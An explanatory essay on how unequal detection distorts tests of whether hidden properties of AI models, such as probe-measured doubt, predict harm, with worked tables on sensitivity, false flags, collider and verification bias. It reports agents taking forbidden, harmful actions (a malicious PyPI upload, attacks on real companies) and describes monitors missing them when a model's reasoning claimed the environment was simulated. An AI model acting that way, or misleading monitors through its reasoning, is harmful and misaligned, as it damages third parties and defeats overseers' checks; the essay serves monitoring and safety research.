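# Testing whether hidden properties of AI models predict harmful behaviour when detection depends on those properties

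## From hidden property to recorded incident

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, sometimes do harm, such as when an agent breaks into a computer or a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts. Researchers want to know beforehand which models, and which runs of a model, are prone to this. Many of them look for a *latent property*, a feature of a model or of its state during a run that they can't observe directly and must infer, for example from activity inside the network, the reasoning the model writes down or its answers to test questions. Then they check whether the property correlates with harm.

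Testing whether a hidden property predicts harmful behaviour requires cases of harm, which usually come from records. *Harmful behaviour* is anything harmful a model did, whether or not anyone noticed. A *recorded incident* is a case that someone noticed and labelled harmful. Some recorded incidents are false alarms, and many harmful cases are never recorded. If the property also changes the chance that someone notices, the records can show a false link between the property and harmful behaviour, or hide a real one.

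Suppose a company's agents have worked through 10,000 tasks, and its researchers have a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and scores some property. Here the property is doubt about whether the task is a simulation. The score is high in a third of the recorded incidents but only a fifth of the other runs. This difference could arise because doubt predicts harm. It could also arise if doubtful agents did no more harm than the rest but were caught more often, perhaps because their reasoning was longer and more hesitant and so drew reviewers' attention.

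In its alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic examined a run in which its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In those sentences, an internal signal for words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence of unspoken doubt. But a single transcript from an incident that had already been detected can't show whether such doubt is associated with runs that do harm or with runs that get detected.

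### From the act to the record

The chain begins with a property of the model's make-up or of its state at some moment, and an act may or may not follow. A run can end before the harm happens, as when the Mythos 5 session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. Whether an act counts as harmful can also depend on facts outside the transcript. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in security exercises where the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The same commands would have hurt nobody on a closed network, so someone reading only the transcript can mistake a real attack for an exercise, or the reverse.

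Next, the run has to leave a log, and someone has to look at it. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that one incident in April 2026 had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found an earlier incident in it, from January.

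At this scale people cannot read everything, so a *monitor*, any automated system that reads transcripts or activations and flags some of them, does the first sorting. Anthropic's second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. The first stage would have dropped any harmful run that lacked the signs it looked for, and Claude would never have reviewed it. Almost all of the 9.2 million flags led to nothing comparable, and *triage*, the sorting of genuine incidents from false alarms, has to handle that volume. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) expects it to get harder to balance sensitivity against the burden of alerts as systems grow.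 The property under study can also interfere at this stage. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's own reasoning misled them.

A reviewer then classifies the flagged case, and that classification can later change. On July 30 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that the internet was a simulation. After a longer study, it described the same transcripts as misalignment involving biased reasoning and recklessness. Other language models did much of the labelling in that study, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade by hand.

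Last, the case enters a dataset. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a case must pass to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable; someone must recognise it as an AI failure; a record must exist and survive; the record must reach a person who reports it; the database must pick up the report; and the case must fit the database's definitions. The biases at these filters multiply. For example, if half of all cases pass each filter, 1.6% enter the database. If some property raises every pass rate to 60%, 4.7% do, almost three times as many, with no difference in harm.

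Databases also include entries that are not separate incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which draws on news reports, for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. They roughly estimated from usage data that about 4 million conversations that year fitted the same description, which would mean the database missed nearly all of them.

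Existing records can also affect which incidents are found later. *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection* (2026), a statistical paper, models repeated monitoring in which past detections form a record that guides later detection. This would happen if a company read more transcripts from models with a bad record.

### Measuring what nobody can see

Probes are the most direct way to measure a hidden property. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) pass labelled prompts through a model and collect the activations at one middle layer, which gives a vector x for each token (a word or a piece of one). They then train a classifier to separate the labels. In the simplest version, the score is the average of w·x over all tokens, where w is a vector of learned weights, and the prompt counts as positive if the score,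 converted to a probability, passes a threshold. Their probes are trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind now uses such probes as monitors in Gemini. Because the score there partly determines which prompts get flagged, a study that correlated the score with flags would partly be comparing the detector with itself.

A probe may also detect something other than what it is named for. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish agents instructed to collude from honest agents and various innocent look-alikes. The probe responded mostly to the instruction. For comparison, the paper trained another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt, so that only their decision to join the scheme or refuse could separate them.

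An easier method is to read what the model writes, especially its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it produces before or between its actions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used GPT-5.4 to grade the output of six models for signs of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. On a scale from 0 (no sign) to 3 (a change of strategy), at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. They also built a probe for evaluation awareness from 16 pairs of prompts, which differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. Across prompts, the probe's results were only weakly related to the written signs, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model. Studies that report "evaluation awareness" can therefore be using either of two nearly unrelated measures.

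A model's written statements also may not match what it can work out. In the PyPI run, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for 1% of its actions, but separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to be real.

Graded trait scores are based on what a model does. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a judge model to score each transcript from 1 to 10 on how far the agent went beyond the user's request and, separately, on how serious the consequences were. The agent continues an existing transcript from a cut-off point, and the judge scores only the continuation, so earlier overeagerness doesn't count. Narrower judges check whether one specific act occurred and label close decisions "tough calls", and the researchers check the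 judges by hand. Because such a score is itself a judgement of behaviour, it can serve as a predictor only for other runs, and using it to predict harm in the transcript it came from would be circular.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire 30 times each and compared their answers with human ratings of their behaviour. The answers were very consistent but barely predicted behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models on four traits and found that self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked.

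Contreras found that self-reports of a trait he calls responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the ratings of language-model judges, but only 0.18 with those of humans who rated samples of the same behaviour. Anyone who had checked the questionnaire against automated judges alone would have thought it sound. He regards the pattern as only suggestive, since it rests on 25 models and a single uncorrected test. It still raises a concern for incident records, because a predictor may agree better with the instrument that scores behaviour than with people's view of that behaviour.

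### Properties of models and properties of runs

A questionnaire profile describes a model as a whole, so Contreras's 258,097 responses gave a sample of 25 models for testing whether higher-scoring models behave differently from lower-scoring ones. Models also differ in developer, size and training and, once in use, in who uses and monitors them. With only 25 models, it is hard to adjust for all these differences.

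Other properties vary between runs or within one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text, and found no lasting mood stored in the network. A score for such a property depends on where in the transcript researchers measure it. In the PyPI run, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers at the peak, soon after it had decided on the upload, but in almost none by the time it published the package. The harmful act may affect any measurement taken after it, so researchers have to measure a predictor before the act.

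A fair comparison of runs uses the same model in the same situation. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of agents that other agents recruit to leak information, compares probe scores only within the same scenario and conversation round. It groups related episodes when calculating error margins because they are not independent evidence. Pooling runs from different models can mislead. If one model shows a lot of doubt and does a lot of harm, and another shows little of either, doubt and harm will correlate across the pooled runs even if doubt does not predict harm within either model.

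Questionnaire answers can reflect a lasting property of a model or only the session in which it gave them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tests whether answers predict behaviour when the questions and the task share a session, and when they are in separate sessions. If an answer predicts behaviour only within its own session, it is evidence about that run, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a trait of the model.

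### Counting harm and counting records

The table fills in the invented example of the 10,000 tasks, as someone who knew the truth about every run would see it.

| | High probe score | Low probe score | All runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Runs | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Harmful and recorded | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Harmless but recorded | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| All recorded incidents | 79 | 156 | 235 |

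The *base rate* is how often the harmful behaviour occurs in a defined population of runs, noticed or not, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful runs that are recorded as harmful, here 140 of 500, or 28%. The *false-flag rate* is the share of harmless runs that are recorded as harmful, here 95 of 9,500, or 1%. Harmless runs are so much more common than harmful ones that, even at this 1% rate, 95 of the 235 recorded incidents are false alarms.

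The *risk ratio* is the rate of harm among runs with the property divided by the rate among runs without it. Both rates are 5%, so the ratio is 1 and the probe score does not predict harm. Calculated from the records alone, the ratio is about 2 (79 in 2,000 divided by 156 in 8,000). The false-flag rate is the same in both columns, so the discrepancy comes entirely from sensitivity, which is 60% for high scores and 20% for low ones. A difference in sensitivity or the false-flag rate between runs with and without the property is called *differential detection*.

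Incident lists also lack the denominator needed to calculate a base rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of bad chatbot responses to users seeking support over suicide or self-harm grew about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the number of conversations in which they could occur roughly tripled. On those rough figures, the base rate fell even though there were more bad responses.

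### Prediction, cause and detection

The second row of the table covers whether a property predicts harm, and answering that question requires some information about the runs that nobody flagged. A property that predicts harm would be useful even if we didn't understand why it does. For example, long and difficult tasks might raise both an agent's doubt and its opportunities to do damage. A high doubt score would then be a fair warning sign, even though lowering it would not prevent any harm.

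Testing whether the property causes harm requires an experiment that changes the property and leaves everything else alone. Sofroniew and colleagues illustrate the approach with a harmless outcome. They first found that activity along their "blissful" vector correlated at 0.71 with how strongly the model preferred an activity. This correlation alone did not show whether the vector influenced the model's choices. They then *steered* the model, adding the vector to its activations as it ran, and the steered activities rose by an average of 212 points on a preference scale.

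Whether the property predicts detection depends only on the harmful runs. In the table, 60% of harmful runs with the property were recorded, compared with 20% of those without it. A developer who mistook this difference for a link between the property and harm might train the model until the high scores disappeared. If the low-score detection rates then applied to every run, recorded incidents would fall from 235 to 195, but there would still be 500 harmful runs.

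## How unequal detection distorts an association

In the 10,000-task example, sensitivity was three times as high for runs with a high probe score, but false flags diluted the difference, so the recorded risk ratio was only about 2. A short formula accounts for both the unequal sensitivity and the false flags.

### The recorded rate

Take one group of transcripts, either those with the property or those without it. Let h be the true rate of harm in the group, s the sensitivity and f the false-flag rate. Harmful transcripts make up a share h of the group, and monitors and reviewers record a share s of them, which adds s × h to the recorded rate. The remaining 1 − h are harmless, and false alarms among them add f × (1 − h). So:

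recorded rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives the same formula for studies that compare a model's responses to different prompts, and traces it to work in epidemiology by Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977).

Now mark the group with the property 1 and the group without it 0. If there are no false flags, the second term vanishes and the recorded risk ratio is:

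(s₁ × h₁) / (s₀ × h₀) = (s₁ / s₀) × (h₁ / h₀)

The first factor, s₁ / s₀, is the *detection ratio*, the sensitivity among cases with the property divided by the sensitivity among cases without it. The second is the true risk ratio. The risk ratio calculated from the records is therefore the true risk ratio multiplied by the detection ratio.

Suppose a company holds 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100,000 have some property. Harm occurs in 0.1% of transcripts whether or not they have the property, so the property does not predict harm. But the company's monitors catch a far larger share of the harmful transcripts that have the property than of those that don't.

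| | With the property | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcripts | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Harmful | 100 | 900 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 15% |
| Harmful and recorded | 60 | 135 |
| Recorded rate, no false flags | 0.060% | 0.015% |
| False-flag rate | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Harmless but recorded | 100 | 180 |
| All recorded incidents | 160 | 315 |
| Recorded rate, with false flags | 0.160% | 0.035% |

Without false flags, the company has 60 incidents in one group and 135 in the other, and the recorded risk ratio is 4. Staff could check all 195 incidents by hand and find every one genuine, but the recorded ratio would still be 4 when the true ratio is 1. The error comes from the 805 harmful transcripts that nobody recorded. Limoncella, Grilli and colleagues (2024) note in *Addressing bias due to measurement error of an outcome with unknown sensitivity* that validation studies of medical databases often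 make only this kind of check, estimating the share of flagged cases that are genuine, because estimating sensitivity for a rare event takes a very large sample.

The lower rows of the table add false flags, at a rate of 0.1% with the property and 0.02% without it, which raises the ratio to about 4.6. The records now overstate harm in the group with the property (160 incidents recorded, 100 actual) and understate it in the group without it (315 recorded, 900 actual). If reviewers removed every false flag, the ratio would only fall back to 4.

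When the true harm rates are equal, the recorded ratio is a weighted average of the detection ratio and the ratio of false-flag rates. Here those are 4 and 5, so the recorded ratio must lie between 4 and 5. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, prove a more general result. If the true risk ratio is at least 1, it is also at least the recorded ratio divided by the larger of the detection and false-flag ratios. In the example that lower bound is 4.6 divided by 5, or about 0.9, so unequal detection could account for the whole association. If the company had good reason, from evidence outside the records, to think that neither ratio was above 2, the true risk ratio would have to be at least 2.3.

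### Spurious, inflated, masked and reversed associations

In the running example, the property has nothing to do with harm, so the association is spurious. The same multiplication can inflate, mask or reverse a real association. The next table leaves out false flags and keeps the harm rate without the property at 0.1%.

| | Harm with the property | Sensitivity with / without | True ratio | Detection ratio | Recorded ratio |
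|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spurious | 0.1% | 60% / 15% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Inflated | 0.2% | 60% / 15% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Masked | 0.4% | 15% / 60% | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Reversed | 0.2% | 15% / 60% | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the masked case, transcripts with the property are four times as likely to be harmful as those without it, but the monitors miss most of the harm in them. This might happen if the property helped a model hide what it was doing. The company records 60 incidents among the 100,000 transcripts with the property and 540 among the 900,000 without it, a rate of 0.06% in both groups, so its researchers would probably drop the probe as uninformative. In the reversed case, they might conclude that the property made the model safer.

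Measurement errors that differ between groups can push a recorded association in either direction, so a recorded ratio of 1 is no more reliable than a recorded ratio of 4. VanderWeele and Li observe that many researchers worry less about measurement error than about other biases, because they expect it to weaken associations and so assume that the true association must be stronger than the one they find. That expectation applies to errors that are equal in both groups, and even then it doesn't always hold.

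The recorded ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the detection ratio, and the records alone aren't enough to separate the two. A recorded ratio of 4 could come from a true ratio of 4 with equal detection, a true ratio of 1 with a detection ratio of 4, or a true ratio of 8 with a detection ratio of one half. More transcripts of the same kind would reduce the statistical error around the 4 but wouldn't help distinguish between these possibilities. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly concludes that, in medical data, observation alone can't settle whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

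Researchers can also measure the property itself unevenly. VanderWeele and Li discuss a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which low social support during pregnancy was associated with higher odds of depression (an *odds ratio* of 1.51, where the odds are the number of cases divided by the number of non-cases). The mothers reported their support at the same time as their depression was assessed, so depression could have affected their reports and produced the entire association. A researcher who searches the transcript of a known incident for signs of evaluation awareness more thoroughly than an ordinary transcript runs a similar risk.

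### When detection is equal

If monitors catch the same share of harm in both groups and never flag a harmless transcript, the detection ratio is 1 and the recorded risk ratio is correct, even if the monitors miss nearly all of the harm. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) uses this argument to defend comparisons between groups of responses. Its automated judge missed many responses that human raters counted as aligned with the state, but its false-flag rate was at most 1.5%. The paper therefore treats its overall figure of 10.91% as a minimum and its odds ratios as roughly right.

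The argument holds only if the judge misses the same share of harmful behaviour in every group, which the paper assumes in its derivation. It also works only because the behaviour was fairly common. With harm at 0.1% and sensitivity at 60%, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 25 false positives for every genuine incident detected.

False flags distort a ratio even when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose harm occurs in 0.4% of transcripts with the property and 0.1% of those without it, and sensitivity is 60% in both groups. Detected genuine incidents then make up 0.24% and 0.06% of transcripts, which preserves the true ratio of 4. A false-flag rate of 0.1% in both groups adds roughly 0.1 percentage points to each figure, giving 0.34% and 0.16%, and the ratio falls to about 2.1. At a false-flag rate of 1%, it would be about 1.2. The same thing happened in the 10,000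 tasks, where genuine incidents alone gave rates of 3% and 1%, and false flags raised these to about 4% and 2%.

Such false flags matter more when the harm is rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a language model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong, even if it finds 90% of the violations.

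A researcher can also compare groups by subtracting one rate from the other. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that if both groups have the same error rates, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f. In the example just given, the true difference of 0.3 points shrinks to 0.18. Equal false flags cancel out in the subtraction, but missed harm does not. Limoncella and colleagues point out that a risk difference is therefore biased whether or not sensitivity is equal. Equal misses shrink the difference without changing the ratio, while equal false flags mainly distort the ratio. When a dataset has only a few harmful cases, detection that is equal on average can still be unequal by chance.

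Collot and colleagues also recommend that developers choose judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and *specificity* (the share of harmless cases that the judge correctly leaves unflagged), because it rises and falls with s − f. In 75% of 100,000 simulated scenarios, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy also ranked models best, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. But each simulated judge had the same error rates for every model, so the simulations don't cover error rates that differ between models. In the running example, the true difference is zero, so multiplying it by any s − f would also give zero, but the recorded rates are 0.06% and 0.015%.

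Ordinary accuracy is even less informative. The monitors in the running example make 1,085 mistakes, including false flags, in 1,000,000 transcripts, so their accuracy is 99.89%. A monitor that never flagged anything would make 1,000 mistakes and have a slightly higher accuracy of 99.90%.

Crayton found that scoring errors that differed between conditions apparently created most of a reported effect. He asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, followed up with various prompts, and used an automatic scorer to count answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer had a high F1 score of 0.916 in a balanced audit of 288 responses. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found; 1 is perfect.) However, its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

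He then compared two prompts on 300 matched pairs of model and question. One prompt asked the model to reconsider, while the other expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. Measured by the automatic scorer, the confident prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points. Measured by a separate language model, which Crayton used as the reference, the rise was 2.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both measures, and one of them hardly changed.

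Crayton compared groups defined by prompts, which he could set, but a latent property has to be inferred. His reference raters are also language models, and with 48 responses per prompt in the balanced audit, he could not statistically rule out equal false-positive rates across the six prompts. The matched comparison is better evidence because it directly measures the scorer's effect on the reported difference. It found an excess of 7 points, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 12.8.

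### Selection into the dataset

So far the researchers have known how many transcripts each group contained. Often they have only a collection of interesting cases, and the way those cases were chosen can alone create an association.

Suppose that 10% of 10,000 transcripts have the property, 10% are harmful, and the two are independent. A team builds a research collection by keeping every transcript that has the property, is harmful, or both.

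| | Harmful | Harmless | Kept | Harm rate among kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With the property | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Without it | 900 | 8,100 | 900 | 100% |

Among the kept transcripts, harm occurs in 10% of those with the property and in all of those without it, because a transcript without the property was kept only if it was harmful. The team left out the 8,100 transcripts with neither the property nor harm, which makes the property appear to protect strongly against harm. Statisticians call this *collider bias*, or selection on a common effect, because the property and the harm both cause a transcript to be kept. A company could run into it by studying transcripts that staff had saved because a probe fired or a customer complained of damage.

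The selection needn't be all or nothing. Suppose the team keeps 90% of transcripts with both features, 50% of those with only one and 10% of those with neither. Harm then occurs in 17% of kept transcripts with the property (90 of 540) and 36% of those without it (450 of 1,260). The general rule is easiest to state for the odds ratio, which selection multiplies by

(k₁₁ × k₀₀) / (k₁₀ × k₀₁)

where k₁₁ is the chance of keeping a transcript with both features, k₀₀ the chance with neither, and k₁₀ and k₀₁ the chances with only the property and only the harm. Here the factor is 0.9 × 0.1 divided by 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.36, so a true odds ratio of 1 becomes 0.36. The factor equals 1, and the odds ratio survives, only if the property multiplies a transcript's chance of being kept by the same amount whether or not the transcript is harmful.

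### Verification bias

Medical researchers face a related problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a more reliable procedure. That procedure may be expensive or invasive, so doctors mostly order it for patients who tested positive. The resulting error is called *verification bias*. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published an early correction for it in 1983.

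*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries. Of 131 patients whose scans looked normal or nearly so, only 57 had the reference test, an angiogram. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of an embolism appeared later. AI developers would do something similar if they had people review flagged transcripts and a language model check the rest. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that when the two groups get different reference tests, the bias can go in either direction. When the unverified patients get no reference test and researchers leave them out, the test's sensitivity comes out too high and its specificity too low.

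A probe can serve as the diagnostic test, with careful review as the reference. Suppose the property in the running example is a high probe score. The probe is useless because harm is equally common at high and low scores. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful transcripts that score high, is 10%, and its specificity, the share of harmless transcripts that score low, is 90%. Now suppose reviewers read a random 60% of the high-scoring transcripts and a random 15% of the low-scoring ones, and label them all correctly. Of the 195 harmful transcripts they find, 60 score high, so the probe's measured sensitivity is 31%, about three times its true value. High-scoring transcripts are equally overrepresented among the harmless ones they read, so measured specificity falls from 90% to 69%.

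Researchers usually summarise a probe by its *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a score with only two levels, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The useless probe has a true AUC of 0.5, and its AUC is still 0.5 among the reviewed transcripts because the errors in sensitivity and specificity cancel. But if the researchers count every unread transcript as harmless, specificity returns to 90% while sensitivity stays at 31%, and the AUC rises to 0.60.

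The harm rate at each score level is also correct in the reviewed transcripts, at 60 in 60,000 and 135 in 135,000, or 0.1% in both. Dividing by the number of transcripts read, rather than the number that exist, removes the false ratio of 4. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* states the condition for this: a test's predictive values (how often positive and negative results are correct) are unbiased if only the test result decides who gets the reference test, but not if other information about the patient plays a part.

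For a probe with many score levels, the measured AUC can be wrong even when what reviewers read depends only on the score. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model with a true AUC of 0.84. The measured AUC was 0.68 when cases close to the model's decision threshold were more likely to be labelled, and 0.91 when clear-cut cases were more likely to be labelled. When the chance of a label depended only on the true outcome, the AUC stayed at 0.84, but the share of positive predictions that were correct changed from 0.75 to 0.61 or 0.86, depending on which outcome was more likely to be labelled.

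If a developer let a probe block obvious attacks automatically and sent only doubtful cases to reviewers, the probe would appear to get worse after deployment because it would be evaluated only on the hard cases. Corbin and colleagues saw this effect when they simulated alerts that discouraged doctors from ordering laboratory tests with predictable results. The tests doctors still ordered had results that were harder to predict, and the measured AUC fell short of the true value by up to 20%. They think a shortfall that large could lead a hospital to abandon a tool that works.

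### Selective labels

Machine learning researchers call the broader problem *selective labels*. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalised it in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating AI systems that assist with such decisions come from the decision system those AI systems are supposed to improve.

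*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on such data learns the probability of the outcome given the case's features and given that someone chose to look, whereas the developer wants the probability given the features alone. Statistical corrections generally require every kind of case to have some chance of receiving a label. Here some kinds have almost no chance, because the people deciding always let them through without checking, so the model can only extrapolate for those cases.

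De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The later outcome is known only if a call worker decided to investigate. In a partly synthetic version of the data, a model trained on the investigated cases did poorly on cases that workers would confidently have dismissed. On the real data the problem was mild, and the model's predictions mostly agreed with the workers' confident dismissals. The researchers could not check those dismissals against outcomes because none were recorded.

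A probe that decides which transcripts people read is an extreme case of unequal detection. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who sees the true label only if the model's score reaches a threshold. Under that rule, reviewers never see a harmful transcript that scores below the threshold, so the probe's measured sensitivity at that threshold is 100%, however many harmful transcripts it misses.

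In practice, reviewers also read some low-scoring transcripts, usually because something else about them looked wrong. Suppose that in the running example reviewers read a random 60% of the high-scoring transcripts, as before, but only the 1,350 low-scoring ones that drew complaints, of which 135 are harmful. The records still contain 60 incidents from high-scoring transcripts and 135 from low-scoring ones. The true risk ratio is still 1, but dividing the recorded incidents by all transcripts gives a ratio of 4. Dividing by only the transcripts that reviewers read gives 0.01, because harm occurs in 0.1% of the high-scoring transcripts they read and 10% of the low-scoring ones.

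*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports what looks like this reversal in hospital data. Doctors use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to help decide which patients need an invasive test for blocked arteries. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the test only if something else is worrying, such as symptoms or a blood result, so among tested patients a normal ECG can be associated with disease. A model given only the ECG can learn this pattern and apply it to people without those other signs.

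Schubert and colleagues trained three models on tested patients to predict who would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients. When used to predict serious cardiac events within 30 days among untested patients, the models had AUCs between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing. The untested patients they rated as riskier tended to have fewer events.

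The different outcome measures for the two groups of patients probably don't explain the reversal on their own, although 30-day events are an imperfect substitute for a missed diagnosis. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on types of heart attack visible in an ECG, and these reached AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and outcome. A model trained on unstable angina, which an ECG may not show, scored 0.310. In their simulation, the reversal appeared only when testing was selective and some of the disease was invisible to the model.

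## Why detection comes to depend on the property

In the hospital data, the signal the models learned from had also helped determine which patients had labels. AI developers can create the same kind of dependence, on purpose or by accident. It could not arise if monitors made no mistakes, but current monitors make many.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but only one contained misbehaviour. The *miss rate*, the share of misbehaviour that a monitor failed to flag (1 minus sensitivity), ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54).

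Miss rates also varied with the kind of misbehaviour. Monitors did best on open violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. They missed far more when a hint in the prompt had steered a model to a wrong answer. Requiring the monitor to quote evidence lowered the miss rate for open violations, though it also raised more false alarms. It did little to lower the miss rate for steered answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the hint's influence is spread through the response, so there is no single passage to quote.

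A property can therefore affect detection just by changing the form of the harm. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of open violations and 40% of subtle ones. If four-fifths of the harm is open in runs with the property and one-fifth in runs without it, sensitivity is 72% with the property and 48% without it. The detection ratio is 1.5, even though the monitor doesn't respond to the property itself. Comparing only runs with the same kind of harm would remove this effect, but the property can also affect detection more directly.

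### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the event, on three of the transcripts. One covered Mythos 5's upload to PyPI. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had mistaken for its fictional target. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into the systems of unrelated organisations and stopped when it recognised a real company.

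The company also tested the classifier behind "auto mode" in Claude Code, its coding tool. This classifier checks each action before the agent carries it out.

| Model | What its reasoning stated | Offline monitor | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Mythos 5 | The environment was simulated | Flagged about 1% of actions | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
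| Research model | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company | Flagged the incident after the model described the harm | 7% |

When Anthropic showed the offline monitor only the user's messages, Mythos 5's tool calls and their results, without the model's reasoning, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%. With the reasoning included, the monitor had accepted the claim that the environment was simulated and classed the activity as allowed. In the research model's transcript, the reasoning helped detection instead. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, and would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and stated it in its reasoning.

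This monitor is therefore less likely to detect harmful behaviour when a model's reasoning is biased, and more likely to detect it when the model acknowledges the harm. A researcher who relied on the monitor's records might conclude that models that admit to harm are more dangerous than models that explain it away.

The comparison with and without reasoning is the best evidence here because it uses the same transcript both times. It doesn't isolate the effect of the claims of simulation, since Anthropic removed all the reasoning at once. A flag rate per action also isn't the same as sensitivity to incidents. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions, so a 1% rate across the whole transcript would mean about 19 flags, but Anthropic judged that the monitor would probably not have flagged the incident. Whether a run becomes a recorded incident also depends on how many flags it needs and how many later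 stages discard. This monitor had a second stage that filtered the flags from the first.

The two systems also ranked the transcripts differently. Mythos 5 had the lowest flag rate from the offline monitor but the highest block rate in auto mode. Anthropic suggests that the research model's block rate was only 7% because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions said not to block. A detection ratio therefore depends on the monitor as well as the property, and changing the monitor can reverse it.

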